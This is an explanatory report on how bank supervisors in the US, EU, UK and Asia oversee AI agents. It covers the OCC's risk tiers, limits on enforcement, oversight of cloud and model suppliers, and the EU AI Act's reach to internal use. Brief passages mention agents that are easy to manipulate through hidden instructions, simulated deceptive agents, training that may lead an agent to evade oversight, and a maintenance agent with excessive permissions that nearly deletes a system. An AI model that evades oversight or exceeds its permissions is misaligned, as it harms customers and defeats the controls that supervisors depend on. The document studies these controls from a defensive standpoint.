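|---|---|
| Purpose | Which payments may the agent release, and what must it never do? |
| Risk | How much could customers lose before someone noticed a fault? |
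| Control | Does the payment software enforce the $500 limit? |
| Oversight | Who answers for the agent, and what do they see each week? |
| Resilience | Can staff stop the agent and keep handling disputes? |
| Assurance | Who has checked that all this works? |

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that, under the purpose pillar, a bank may write down its agent's boundaries in testable terms. "May release up to $500 to a recipient whom the customer has paid before" would meet that standard better than "helps to resolve disputes", which would fail it, because an auditor can search the log for releases that break the $500 rule.

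A precise purpose also lets an examiner object to an action that turned out well. The OCC wrote that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the payment agent refunds a $30 fee to a customer who was entitled to the refund. Nobody has lost anything, but the agent has used an authority that nobody meant to give it, and it might next use that authority to refund $3,000 by mistake.

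For the risk pillar, the OCC suggests assessing each use of an agent before it starts and again after a material change. If an agent that only recommended outcomes now also releases money, the bank could not rely on the earlier assessment.

Control is the broadest pillar. It covers human approval, data quality and privacy, legal compliance, and cybersecurity. Greenberg Traurig identifies safeguards suited to agents, including the narrowest workable permissions, limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and automatic cut-offs. For the payment agent, an examiner could ask to see the software block a release of $501. This test takes a minute and is better evidence than a written policy. She could also ask what the agent does with a document that contains hidden instructions.

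The oversight pillar covers who monitors the agent and what information they receive. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. If 99.9% of the agent's releases are correct, the weekly report will look excellent, but the bank still needs to know whether the other 0.1% are scattered mistakes or all went to the same recipient.

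Resilience includes handling an agent that keeps running and responds quickly but does the wrong thing, which ordinary IT monitoring can miss. The bank therefore needs a way to suspend the agent even when nothing has crashed, and then a way to help the people it harmed. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) says the OCC suggests finding everyone affected, assessing each person's loss, and having someone independent confirm that this work is complete. If the payment agent wrongly released 200 payments, the bank would need to assess the losses from all 200, even if only 40 customers complained.

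Assurance is the evidence that the other arrangements work. It includes tests in which staff deliberately attack the agent, internal audit reviews, and records good enough to reconstruct an important action. It also includes the bank's evidence about its suppliers, although what a bank can learn about a bought model depends largely on its contract and on supervisors' separate powers over suppliers.

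### The four tiers

The OCC also gives examiners an example of how to rank a bank's uses of AI into tiers. The ranking is based on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. Crowell & Moring reproduce the tiers in full.

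| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversal and a high impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, access to markets |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision while a person monitors; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted loan underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, help with changes to internal code or data access |
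| 3, moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data; people keep full control | Internal productivity tools, general help with code, answers to employees' questions |

The payment agent matches two of the Tier 1 examples when it releases money by itself. It is harder to classify when an employee must approve each release. Tier 3's profile includes mandatory human approval, but the agent reads sensitive account histories and the bank may never recover money sent to a fraudster, so Tier 2 seems a better fit. The bank would also need to show that employees actually review the payments. If reviewers had 30 seconds for each payment and approved nearly all of them, an examiner could fairly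 treat the agent as partly autonomous and move it back to Tier 1.

Help with code appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, so a tool's name is a poor guide to its risk. A coding agent that suggests a better variable name is harmless, but if the same agent changes the code that sets the $500 limit, it can affect every payment below the new limit. New York's financial regulator said in a May 2026 advisory that banks may need extra testing and human review of AI-written code before it goes into live systems, according to Crowell & Moring.

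The tiers have no scoring formula or fixed list of controls, so two careful examiners could place the same agent in different tiers. The OCC accepts this in return for flexibility, since banks would be tempted to design their answers around a formula.

### Why authority counts for more than sophistication

The OCC gives technical sophistication little weight because a simple program can do more damage than an advanced one. Suppose the invented bank has a ten-line script that releases held payments after 48 hours if nobody has objected, and an employee changes 48 to 4 by mistake. The script could then wrongly release 500 payments averaging $300 within an hour, for a total of $150,000. A far more advanced model that drafts letters could produce 500 bad drafts in the same time, but they would cost the bank nothing until an employee sent one.

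The expected loss from an agent depends on how often it errs, how much each error costs and how many errors happen before someone stops it. Sophistication mainly affects the error rate, which may well be lower for a better model. Permissions largely determine how much each error costs. Autonomy affects the number of errors, because an employee who must approve each action has a chance to catch the first one. A bank can therefore make an agent much more dangerous by raising a limit or removing an approval step, even if the model stays the same.

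An agent's sophistication still matters somewhat. The script fails the same way each time, so a programmer can find the fault by reading ten lines. A language model is less consistent and easier to manipulate, so its errors are harder to predict and test for. The OCC partly accounts for this by including explainability and origin among its seven factors. Examiners who looked only at permissions would miss an agent that stays within its limits but is easy to manipulate.

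### Enforcing a framework that sets no requirements

The OCC wrote its framework in permissive language. A bank "may" document its agent's purpose and "could" strengthen its controls as the stakes rise. The OCC states that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations and that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under OCC regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners will not issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for "non-compliance" with guidance, although they may mention guidance as an example of sound practice.

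How supervisors examine an agent depends on what the bank has done wrong. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank to investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised transfer, normally within ten business days. The duty is the same whether a clerk or an agent investigates.

| What the examiner finds | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has never tested the agent's shutdown | Observation | It departs from a suggested practice but breaks no law |
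| The agent closes disputes without a proper investigation | MRA possible | The bank has violated Regulation E |
| The agent has no daily limit, and a fault could drain much of the bank's capital | MRA possible before any loss | An imprudent practice could cause material financial harm |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has primary responsibility for Regulation E at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so it might handle the second finding while another supervisor handles the first.

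The third finding depends heavily on the size of the bank. If all 20,000 of the agent's daily actions were wrong releases of $500, the bank would lose $10 million in a day. That is 10% of the capital of a bank with $100 million in capital, and 0.05% for a bank with $20 billion. An examiner could probably issue an MRA to the small bank but not to the large one, even though the same number of customers would have lost the same amount of money.

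Examiners therefore generally have little to enforce until a bank breaks the law, when they can do much more. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a possible future legal violation is not enough for a matter requiring attention (MRA). An examiner who is sure that an agent will eventually mishandle disputes may have to wait until it does, unless the sums are large enough to threaten the bank.

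The OCC mainly argues that supervision should be neutral between technologies. A wrong payment harms a customer equally whether an agent, a clerk or an old mainframe made it, and National Law Review describes the aim as judging the risk of an application rather than restricting a bank merely because it uses something new. Detailed rules about today's agents could also be out of date within a year, and a special category for AI would tempt banks to relabel their agents as ordinary software. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use, even though federal guidance did not set rules.

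Examiners keep some influence even without enforcement. They can ask for the shutdown test results, record that none exist and ask again the next year. Jones Day expects them to refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, and few bank managers would want to explain after a large loss why they had ignored the point twice. It is hard to measure how well this works because the conversations are confidential.

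The OCC's framework treats AI like other technology and makes its advice optional, but the first choice does not explain the second. A regulator could require banks to be able to stop any automated system that moves money and reverse its transactions. Such a rule would cover agents, scripts and mainframes without mentioning AI, and an examiner could enforce it.

### What supervisors elsewhere require

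Europe comes closest to that combination. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, issued a letter on AI in July 2026 and has been mapping how banks use the technology. A letter cannot create legal duties, but ECB inspectors can also rely on DORA, an EU law that requires banks to identify their IT systems, test them, detect unusual activity and plan for recovery.

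| Supervisor | Main text | Does it bind banks? | Does it name agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiner framework, November 2026 | No | Yes |
| US state agencies | CSBS framework, September 2026 | No | Yes |
| ECB | DORA, alongside the July 2026 letter | DORA does; the letter does not | DORA does not |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, UK | Statement on model risk, in force since May 2024 | It sets expectations, not rules | No |
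| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | No | Yes |
| Bank of Thailand | AI policy, 2025 | It is a guideline, with specific requirements | It covers AI that approves transfers |

As the table shows, none of the texts that mention agents binds banks. DORA, the only one that clearly does, could hardly have mentioned agents, because the EU adopted it in 2022 and binding law usually takes years to write. An inspector can still apply DORA to an agent. If the invented bank operated in the euro area and had left the payment agent out of its records of IT systems, the inspector could cite a breach of DORA without first proving that the omission threatened the bank's finances. But she would have to think of asking about agents, and a text like the OCC's helps by reminding her to.

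Mapping which banks use agents to move money lets a supervisor send its few specialists there first, and it may notice that many banks depend on the same model. Mapping cannot show whether a bank's controls work, because it relies on what the bank reports about itself. Outsiders learn little more from the ECB than from the OCC. The ECB publishes the extra capital it requires of each large bank, but a reader cannot tell from that figure whether weak control of agents affected it.

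In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a statement on model risk management that covers AI models. It applies fully only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and the PRA wrote it in 2023 for models rather than systems that act. Other British rules are binding and apply whatever technology a bank uses. Banks must be able to keep their most important services running within limits they set in advance, and they must name a senior manager responsible for each main area of the business. The second rule addresses only part of the American critic's question about accountability, because the executive it identifies is responsible for payments as a whole and may never have heard of the payment agent.

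The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover AI agents. It planned a 12-month transition after the final version, so even if it completed the guidelines in mid-2026, they would not apply in full until mid-2027. Singapore does not penalise banks for failing to follow guidelines, but MAS can consider such failures when it assesses a bank's overall risk. This gives the guidelines a little more force than the OCC's framework, which banks can ignore when they review their own controls.

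Thailand's central bank has been the most specific, requiring a person to take part when AI approves a transfer. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the invented bank's agent from releasing even $50 by itself. An inspector could check compliance simply by looking for releases without a named approver. But the bank would need many more reviewers, and a tired employee who approves everything would satisfy the wording as well as a careful one. The OCC's approach lets the bank concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest payments, but an examiner then has to judge whether it chose the right payments.

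Some American states have gone beyond the shared framework. Michigan expects financial firms to keep a written programme for their AI systems, and Connecticut's banking department confirmed in September that it plans to review those systems and how firms govern them, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A bank that operates in several states may therefore face different questions about the same agent.

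The Financial Stability Board does not supervise banks, so its 12 proposed practices are not binding. Respondents to its June 2026 consultation wrote at length about agents. National supervisors often build on the Board's work, and a shared list could spare an international bank from preparing separate evidence for each country. But a supervisor that adopted the 12 practices unchanged would still have to decide which ones a bank must follow.

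## How supervision reaches the cloud and model providers behind a bank

The hypothetical bank answers to its supervisor for the payment-dispute agent, but its suppliers hold some of the records that could explain what the agent did. Supervisors can seek these records through the bank's contracts with its suppliers or through legal powers over the suppliers themselves. The EU, the UK and the US all have such powers. These powers probably also cover the agents that a cloud provider uses to maintain its own servers, although lawmakers did not have agents in mind.

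### What the bank can see at each link

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) describes the access a regulated company usually has when it uses a supplier's model over a network connection. The table applies that description to the invented bank and adds the cloud provider's maintenance agent.

| Link | What the bank sees | What it may see if its contract says so | What it normally cannot see |
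|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own software | The agent's requests, the approvals and the payments | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| The model | What the bank sent and what came back | Notice of updates; a right to stay on one version | Training data and the model's internal workings |
| The servers | Whether its own service is running | Incident reports and audits | The maintenance agent's permissions and action log |

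Notice of model updates helps a bank find the cause of an agent's errors. Suppose the developer updates the model on Monday night and the agent wrongly releases 12 payments on Tuesday. A bank that doesn't know about the update may spend days looking for a fault in its own settings. If it reruns the 12 cases on Thursday, it tests whatever version the developer is supplying by then. A bank with the right to stay on one version, known as pinning, can rerun the cases on the version that handled them and test a new version before switching.

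Lim gives an example of a fault that appears slowly. Monitoring software detects that an agent is recommending more and more holds on payments to one type of merchant. With full access, the company could inspect the model's internal records and rerun old cases on the same version. With ordinary access, it has its own logs, a model that may have changed, and whatever help the supplier must give under its contract. The company can still detect the fault, but may never be able to explain it to an examiner.

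### What a contract can add

An audit right lets a bank, or someone it appoints, inspect a supplier's records and premises. DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, requires banks to include this right, for themselves and their supervisor, in contracts for services that support critical or important functions. Under these contracts, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect the service. In the United States, supervisory guidance recommends such terms, but banks generally have to negotiate for them.

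The law firm Mayer Brown recommends safeguards for cases where a supplier operates an agent on a bank's behalf. The contract would state what the agent may do and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. The supplier would report every action outside those limits, including those too minor for the bank to claim compensation. The bank would list each of the supplier's agents separately in its agent inventory. The OCC does not require these measures. They suit an agent that works for one bank better than a cloud provider's maintenance agent that serves thousands of customers, because the provider is unlikely to negotiate the agent's limits with each customer.

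Audit rights are also hard to exercise when many firms share a provider. If 3,000 financial firms each spent five days a year auditing the same cloud provider, the provider would have about 60 audits in progress on an average working day. DORA therefore lets a firm and its provider agree on other forms of assurance when an audit would affect other customers, and many banks accept an independent auditor's report instead.

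A bank also needs bargaining power to get good terms, and skilled staff to use them. Lim points out that having a legal right to receive logs is different from being able to interpret them or challenge a supplier's account.

### What it costs to make up for missing access

Some researchers call the cost of monitoring and restricting an AI system the "control tax". Lim argues that their estimates leave something out, because they assume that whoever uses the model can observe and interrupt it. A company that rents its model has to pay for substitutes, which Lim calls the "sovereignty discount cost":

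realised control tax = instrumented-control cost + sovereignty discount cost

"Instrumented-control cost" is what the controls would cost a company with full access. The other term can be money, delay, remaining risk or useful work the company no longer lets the agent do. It is infinite when no payment can replace the missing access.

Lim's example is a fictional company that runs a country's payment system and uses a foreign supplier's model to sort disputed payments and draft notes on them. The agent could cause four classes of harm, from least to most severe:

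1. It wrongly holds or releases one payment.
2. It makes the same misjudgement in many cases before anyone notices.
3. It exposes protected personal financial data.
4. It takes an action that could disturb settlement, the final transfer of money between banks.

The company responds to missing access in four ways. It negotiates for logs, notices and audit rights. It builds a gateway, which is its own software that every request from the agent must pass through and that can hold or block the request. It hires people who can question the supplier's claims. It also keeps the agent away from some tasks altogether, especially anything close to settlement. Like other checks on single actions, a gateway works well against one wrong release but less well against a pattern of misjudgements or a hidden data leak.

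To test the idea, Lim simulated 1.35 million dispute cases with different combinations of access and controls. In the results below, a "failure" is any of the four harms, and a failure is "explained" if the available records are enough to reconstruct it.

| Comparison | Measure | Less access or fewer limits | More access or tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gateway, or a gateway | Failures | 5.5% | 3.1% |
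| No gateway, or a gateway | Successful interventions | 0.5% | 39.5% |
| No input and output logs, or complete ones | Failures explained | 0% | 78.6% |
| Model version not pinned, or pinned | Failures explained | 5.3% | 99.9% |
| All tools, or a restricted set | Failures | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| All tools, or a restricted set | Tasks completed successfully | 84.5% | 60.1% |

These figures are illustrative. Lim used no real payments, institutions or AI models, and says the results do not measure any actual system. The agents were scripts written to behave honestly, carelessly or deceptively.

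Much of the result also follows from the rules of the simulation. Lim counted a failure as explained only when the company had enough records, so adding records was bound to help. A monitor without a gateway had almost no way to stop anything. The simulation covered only 20 selected combinations of access, so the cases without a gateway may also have lacked other kinds of access, and the gateway may not explain all of the drop in the failure rate. The agent's script mattered more than the gateway. The honest agent failed in 1.0% of cases and the careless one in 6.8%.

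The simulation's costs also have no units, so they can't be read as amounts of money. Some set-ups with limited access had lower costs than full access because they let the agent do less or left more failures unexplained. Lim interprets this as the cost moving elsewhere, which seems right. For example, a bank that stops its agent from releasing payments spends less on monitoring but has to pay employees to release them.

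The practical advice does not depend on the percentages. Lim finds some support both for the view that a company should not trust controls it cannot verify and for the view that only a country with its own models and data centres has lasting control. But Lim considers neither practical for many countries in the near term. Lim's working approach is to decide how much access each kind of harm requires, and to rely on contracts, monitoring or a narrower set of tasks where that access is missing. The invented bank already has the most important control over releasing payments, because its own payment software enforces the $500 limit. This also strengthens Wang's argument that final authority over an action belongs to the deployer, since a bank without a gateway would have no way to enforce that authority.

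But the gateway receives only requests from the bank's own agent. If the cloud provider's agent restarts a server halfway through an investigation, no request passes through the bank's software, so someone would have to examine the provider to find out why.

### Why supervisors look beyond individual banks

Each bank sees only its own service, which makes a shared fault hard to recognise. Suppose 100 banks use the same model, and each normally makes one wrong release a day. Then an update doubles the error rate. Each bank now sees about two wrong releases a day, which could easily be bad luck. The total across all 100 banks rises from about 100 a day to about 200, which is too large an increase to be bad luck.

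Rules in the Bank of England's *PS7/26* require firms to report serious incidents and their material arrangements with suppliers. These reports can show the PRA which banks depend on the same company, but not a small rise in errors at each of them. A supervisor would notice such a rise only if it collected the error figures.

Large failures are easier to see. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms at once. Cloud contracts commonly divide security and maintenance tasks between the provider and the customer. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a statement of what British regulators expect from critical suppliers, notes that such a contract covers only those two parties, not the combined effect when one provider's failure affects many banks that also depend on each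 other.

### Three routes to the supplier

A critical third party is a supplier that authorities oversee directly because many financial firms depend on it. The EU and the UK name such suppliers individually. The United States has no equivalent list, but the 1962 Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine work that banks outsource.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 19 providers named in November 2025 | Four providers, since 13 July 2026 | Companies that perform certain services for banks |
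| Power to inspect | Information requests, investigations and on-site inspections | Information requests, on-site reviews and reports by outside experts | Examination as if the bank did the work itself |
| Power to sanction | Daily fines for obstructing oversight; as a last resort, banks may have to stop using the provider | Binding directions, public censure, and limits or bans on serving financial firms | Orders to carry out the Act, and pressure through the bank |
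| What the public sees | The list of providers and, normally, any fines | The list of providers and any censure | No list; examination reports are confidential |

**The European Union.** Three EU financial authorities jointly choose which providers to oversee, and one of them leads the oversight of each provider. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the first 19 chosen, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Mondaq reports that the authorities considered how important each provider was to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities must update the list every year.

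After an inspection, the lead authority can recommend changes, but it cannot fine a provider for rejecting them. Under DORA, it can fine a provider only for withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report what it has done about the recommendations. The maximum fine is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, charged each day for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. If a provider gives no good reason for rejecting a recommendation, the authority can say so publicly. National supervisors can eventually order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, but moving a bank to another cloud can take years, so this threat is hard to carry out.

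Another limit is that the lead authority can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. It can still request documents, but a provider that runs its maintenance agent from Seattle could refuse to let inspectors observe the agent there.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates providers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The first four it designated are companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators can demand information from other companies in the same group, which matters because a designated Irish or Luxembourg subsidiary may not hold the records of an agent that its American parent operates.

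The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that regulators can direct a provider to do something or stop doing it, so their demands can be binding, unlike the EU's recommendations. The British regime has no fines. Its strongest sanction, a ban on serving financial firms, has the same weakness as the EU's last resort, because it would also hurt the banks.

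The regime is still at an early stage. Each provider had to give the regulators an interim self-assessment by mid-October 2026 and has until July 2027 to map the people, technology and suppliers behind its most important services. Banks will receive only the later annual self-assessments, and the provider can remove sensitive passages from those.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine a contractor's work for a bank as thoroughly as if the bank did it itself. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The Act's 1962 wording covers services such as bookkeeping and "similar functions", and regulators have long read it to include data processing. A company that only licenses a model to a bank could more easily argue that the Act does not apply. Client banks can obtain parts of an examination report, but they may not publish them.

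None of these routes reaches every model developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither the EU's first list nor the British one. Google and Microsoft are on both, but mainly because banks rely on their cloud services. British regulators might reach other developers indirectly, because a designated provider must take reasonable steps to get its essential suppliers to cooperate with the regulators and give them relevant information. This would help only if the model were essential to a service whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury could also designate a model developer directly. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) says further designations are likely.

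### Whether the powers reach a provider's own agents

The British rules are the clearest on this. Under them, a service is systemic if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated provider must do what it reasonably can to make the technology behind such a service resilient, including any technology that "maintains or supports" the service. An agent that repairs the service's servers fits this description, even though no customer uses it. The Bank of England also lists AI models, though not agents, among the resources that a provider might map.

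The rules on changes could affect such an agent even more. A provider must assess, record, test and approve any change to a systemic service, or to the technology behind it, before making the change. An agent that restarts servers within seconds cannot wait for someone to approve each restart. The provider could approve a type of restart in advance and let the agent perform it under certain conditions, but regulators would have to decide whether that is enough. If they accepted any general approval, the requirement would do little to restrain the agent.

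HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms that oversight covers only a provider's systemic services, so agents used elsewhere in the company fall outside it. Amazon's December 2025 failure, for example, affected a tool for tracking cloud spending, which probably would not count as systemic. Neither the Treasury nor the FCA named the systemic services when they announced the designations, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which services are covered.

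Even for a systemic service, a provider must report an incident only if it seriously disrupts the service or may seriously harm customers' data or other assets. The provider therefore does not have to report every mistake its agent makes. When an incident is reportable, the provider must send regulators and affected firms a first report as soon as practicable and a final report describing the root causes, normally within 30 working days of the repair. None of the required contents is specifically about agents. If an engineer stopped an agent just before it deleted an important system, the episode might appear only as part of a total in the annual self-assessment.

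The EU and US powers also seem broad enough, though they are less specifically worded. DORA requires the lead authority to assess how a provider manages the technology risks it poses to financial firms, including how it monitors and tests its systems. In the United States, an examiner could treat the maintenance agent as part of how the provider performs its work for the bank, if the Act covers that work. But supervisors under all three regimes can keep their ordinary findings private, so a bank's customers may never know whether supervisors asked about the agent.

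### Objections to designation

Designation might make banks less careful, because a bank could assume that it no longer needs to watch its cloud provider when three regulators are doing so. The FCA says that banks are still responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures. The Bank of England expects the same checks whether or not a supplier is designated, and forbids designated providers from advertising their status as an official endorsement or an advantage for customers.

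That settles who is responsible, but it does not show how banks will behave. Most firms in the British survey already relied mainly on suppliers' assurances for the most important AI they bought, and a busy manager could easily treat designation as one more assurance. Regulators could check whether this happens by comparing how thoroughly banks review the four providers before and after July 2026.

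The Bank of England's *Operational resilience critical third parties to the UK financial sector*, which responds to comments on the draft rules, reports that four providers objected to disclosing weaknesses they had not yet repaired. They worried that describing such a weakness to regulators and every affected bank would give attackers many more places to steal the description from. The regulators agreed and removed the requirement, although providers still have to find and fix weaknesses promptly.

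This is sensible for an ordinary software flaw that a provider can patch in a few days, but less so for agents. The respondents defined a vulnerability as a weakness in an asset or control that a threat could exploit, and a maintenance agent with far too many permissions would fit that definition. Narrowing those permissions could take months if the provider's repairs depend on them. During that time, the provider would not have to volunteer information about the problem to the regulators or to the banks whose servers the agent can reach.

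## Where AI laws and infrastructure rules reach internal use

A company that sells an AI system may take on legal duties by doing so. If it builds the system only for its own use, a product law may never apply because there is no sale. The EU AI Act deals with this by treating a company's first use of its own system much like a sale. California and New York instead regulate companies that train the most advanced models, and ask them about some of their internal use. Rules for electricity and health care apply to organisations because of the services they provide, so they cover internal software even though they do not mention agents.

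### Own use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment in the EU can therefore fall under the Act. This is the natural reading, although nobody has yet tested its limits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this definition unchanged.

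The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a bank could not use this second exemption for a trial in which its agent releases real payments.

Moving the agent outside the EU would not necessarily avoid the Act either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Act also covers systems whose outputs people use in the EU. The Act therefore probably applies to a cloud provider's agent that runs in Seattle and restarts servers in Frankfurt.

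An organisation's duties depend on whether it built the agent. The Act calls a system's developer its "provider", and a company can become one by putting a system into service under its own name. A bank that buys a finished agent is only a deployer. The invented bank connected a bought model to its own payment software, so it is probably both provider and deployer of the resulting agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that the law then treats the model and the agent separately, with the AI company responsible for the model and the bank for the agent.

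### Which internal agents are high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk, whatever its design, if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues found no legal definition of an agent in the Act, and the 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. That code does not affect developers of credit and infrastructure systems, who assess their own compliance.

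| Internal agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The invented bank's payment-dispute agent | Probably not | Annex III does not include payment disputes |
| An agent that scores people's loan applications | Yes | Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III includes recruitment |
| An agent that restarts a cloud provider's servers | Usually not | It keeps a service running but does not normally protect anyone's safety |
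| An agent that controls pressure in a gas network | Probably | Its failure could endanger people |
| An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Annex III includes emergency triage |

A bank supervisor might find it odd that the bank's recruitment agent is high-risk under the Act and its payment agent is not, since the OCC lists an autonomous payment agent among its examples for the highest tier. The Act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it singles out decisions about who gets a job or a loan. Its credit category covers loans to individuals but not to companies, and excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A customer whose claim the payment agent rejects may still have a right to human review under EU data protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

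Annex III also covers "safety components" of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Payment systems are not on this list. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that a company uses solely for automation, performance or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

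That exception could matter a great deal for cloud providers. A provider could describe its maintenance agent as an efficiency tool, and the European Union confirms that the developer decides a system's intended purpose. But the test of what happens if the system fails does not depend on that description. If a bad repair cut off a hospital's patient records, the hospital could argue that the agent had endangered its patients. The provider would reply that the hospital should have had a backup. The Act does not settle who is right.

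### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Every organisation that uses AI must already help its staff learn about it, but the amendment removed the requirement to ensure that they know enough.

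Many agents will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after those dates. The duties apply to systems already in service when they begin only once their design changes significantly. If the invented bank starts using a loan agent in November 2027, it has no high-risk duties until it significantly changes the agent's design. A bank that introduces a new design in January 2028 has them from the first day. The exemption also covers later copies, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

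How long an agent stays exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant change. If a routine model update counts, most agents will lose the exemption within months, but if it doesn't, an agent could change almost completely in small steps and remain exempt. An agent's behaviour can also drift while it is in use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift. The Act could therefore prohibit such an agent at one bank but allow it at another that had started using it earlier.

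### Who has to oversee a high-risk agent

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's rules on human oversight suit agents badly, because companies want agents to work largely without people. They also criticise the duties of companies that develop systems and models. A related worry is that the developer must make oversight possible, but only the deployer can make sure it happens.

One of their examples shows why the deployer matters: an agent's results at its developer's office can be a poor guide to how it performs elsewhere. Anthropic had an agent run a small vending business in its office, and the agent lost money. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

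For high-risk systems, the Act does give deployers substantial duties, mostly in Article 26.

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Appoint people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
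| Problems in use | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Information | Write instructions for use | Follow the instructions, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to score people's credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to an authority. Infrastructure safety components are exempt from that assessment.

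Deployers of high-risk agents therefore have significant duties. The criticism that deployers have little to do is much stronger for all other agents, including the payment agent, because Article 26 does not apply to them. The invented bank could let that agent release payments without appointing anyone to watch it and would not break the Act.

Article 26 also leaves the quality of oversight largely to the deployer. If the bank sent the employee overseeing its loan agent more requests than she could properly review, a regulator could argue that the "support" Article 26 requires includes enough time, though the Act doesn't specify how much. Nannini and colleagues add that training by trial and reward may lead an agent to evade oversight.

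Some deployers may not know about these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many regard the work as "the vendor's job", but it draws on one consultant's experience with clients, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

The amendment may help organisations that build high-risk agents from bought parts. A company that supplies a model for such an agent must agree in writing with the agent's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs. Authorities can now fine suppliers that do not. The invented bank could use this rule to learn more about the model behind a loan agent. The rule would not help with the payment agent, which is probably not high-risk.

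If a bank turns a finished product into a high-risk system, a separate rule makes the bank the developer and requires the original vendor to share technical documents and known faults. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not use its product for high-risk purposes. Many vendors will probably add such a sentence to their terms.

### What the registers show

Developers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in a public EU database. They register infrastructure systems at national level instead, as the European Commission's *Article 49* explains. The Act does not require countries to publish those national registers, so hospitals and factories that depend on a power grid may not know that its operator uses a high-risk agent, even if a national authority does.

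The public database also contains little information about who uses a system. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a deployer has to register its use only if it is a public body. A public hospital that buys a triage agent therefore has to register its use, while a private hospital does not. If the invented bank builds its own loan agent, it must register as the developer, and anyone can find the entry. If it buys an identical agent, the database lists the vendor's product but not the bank.

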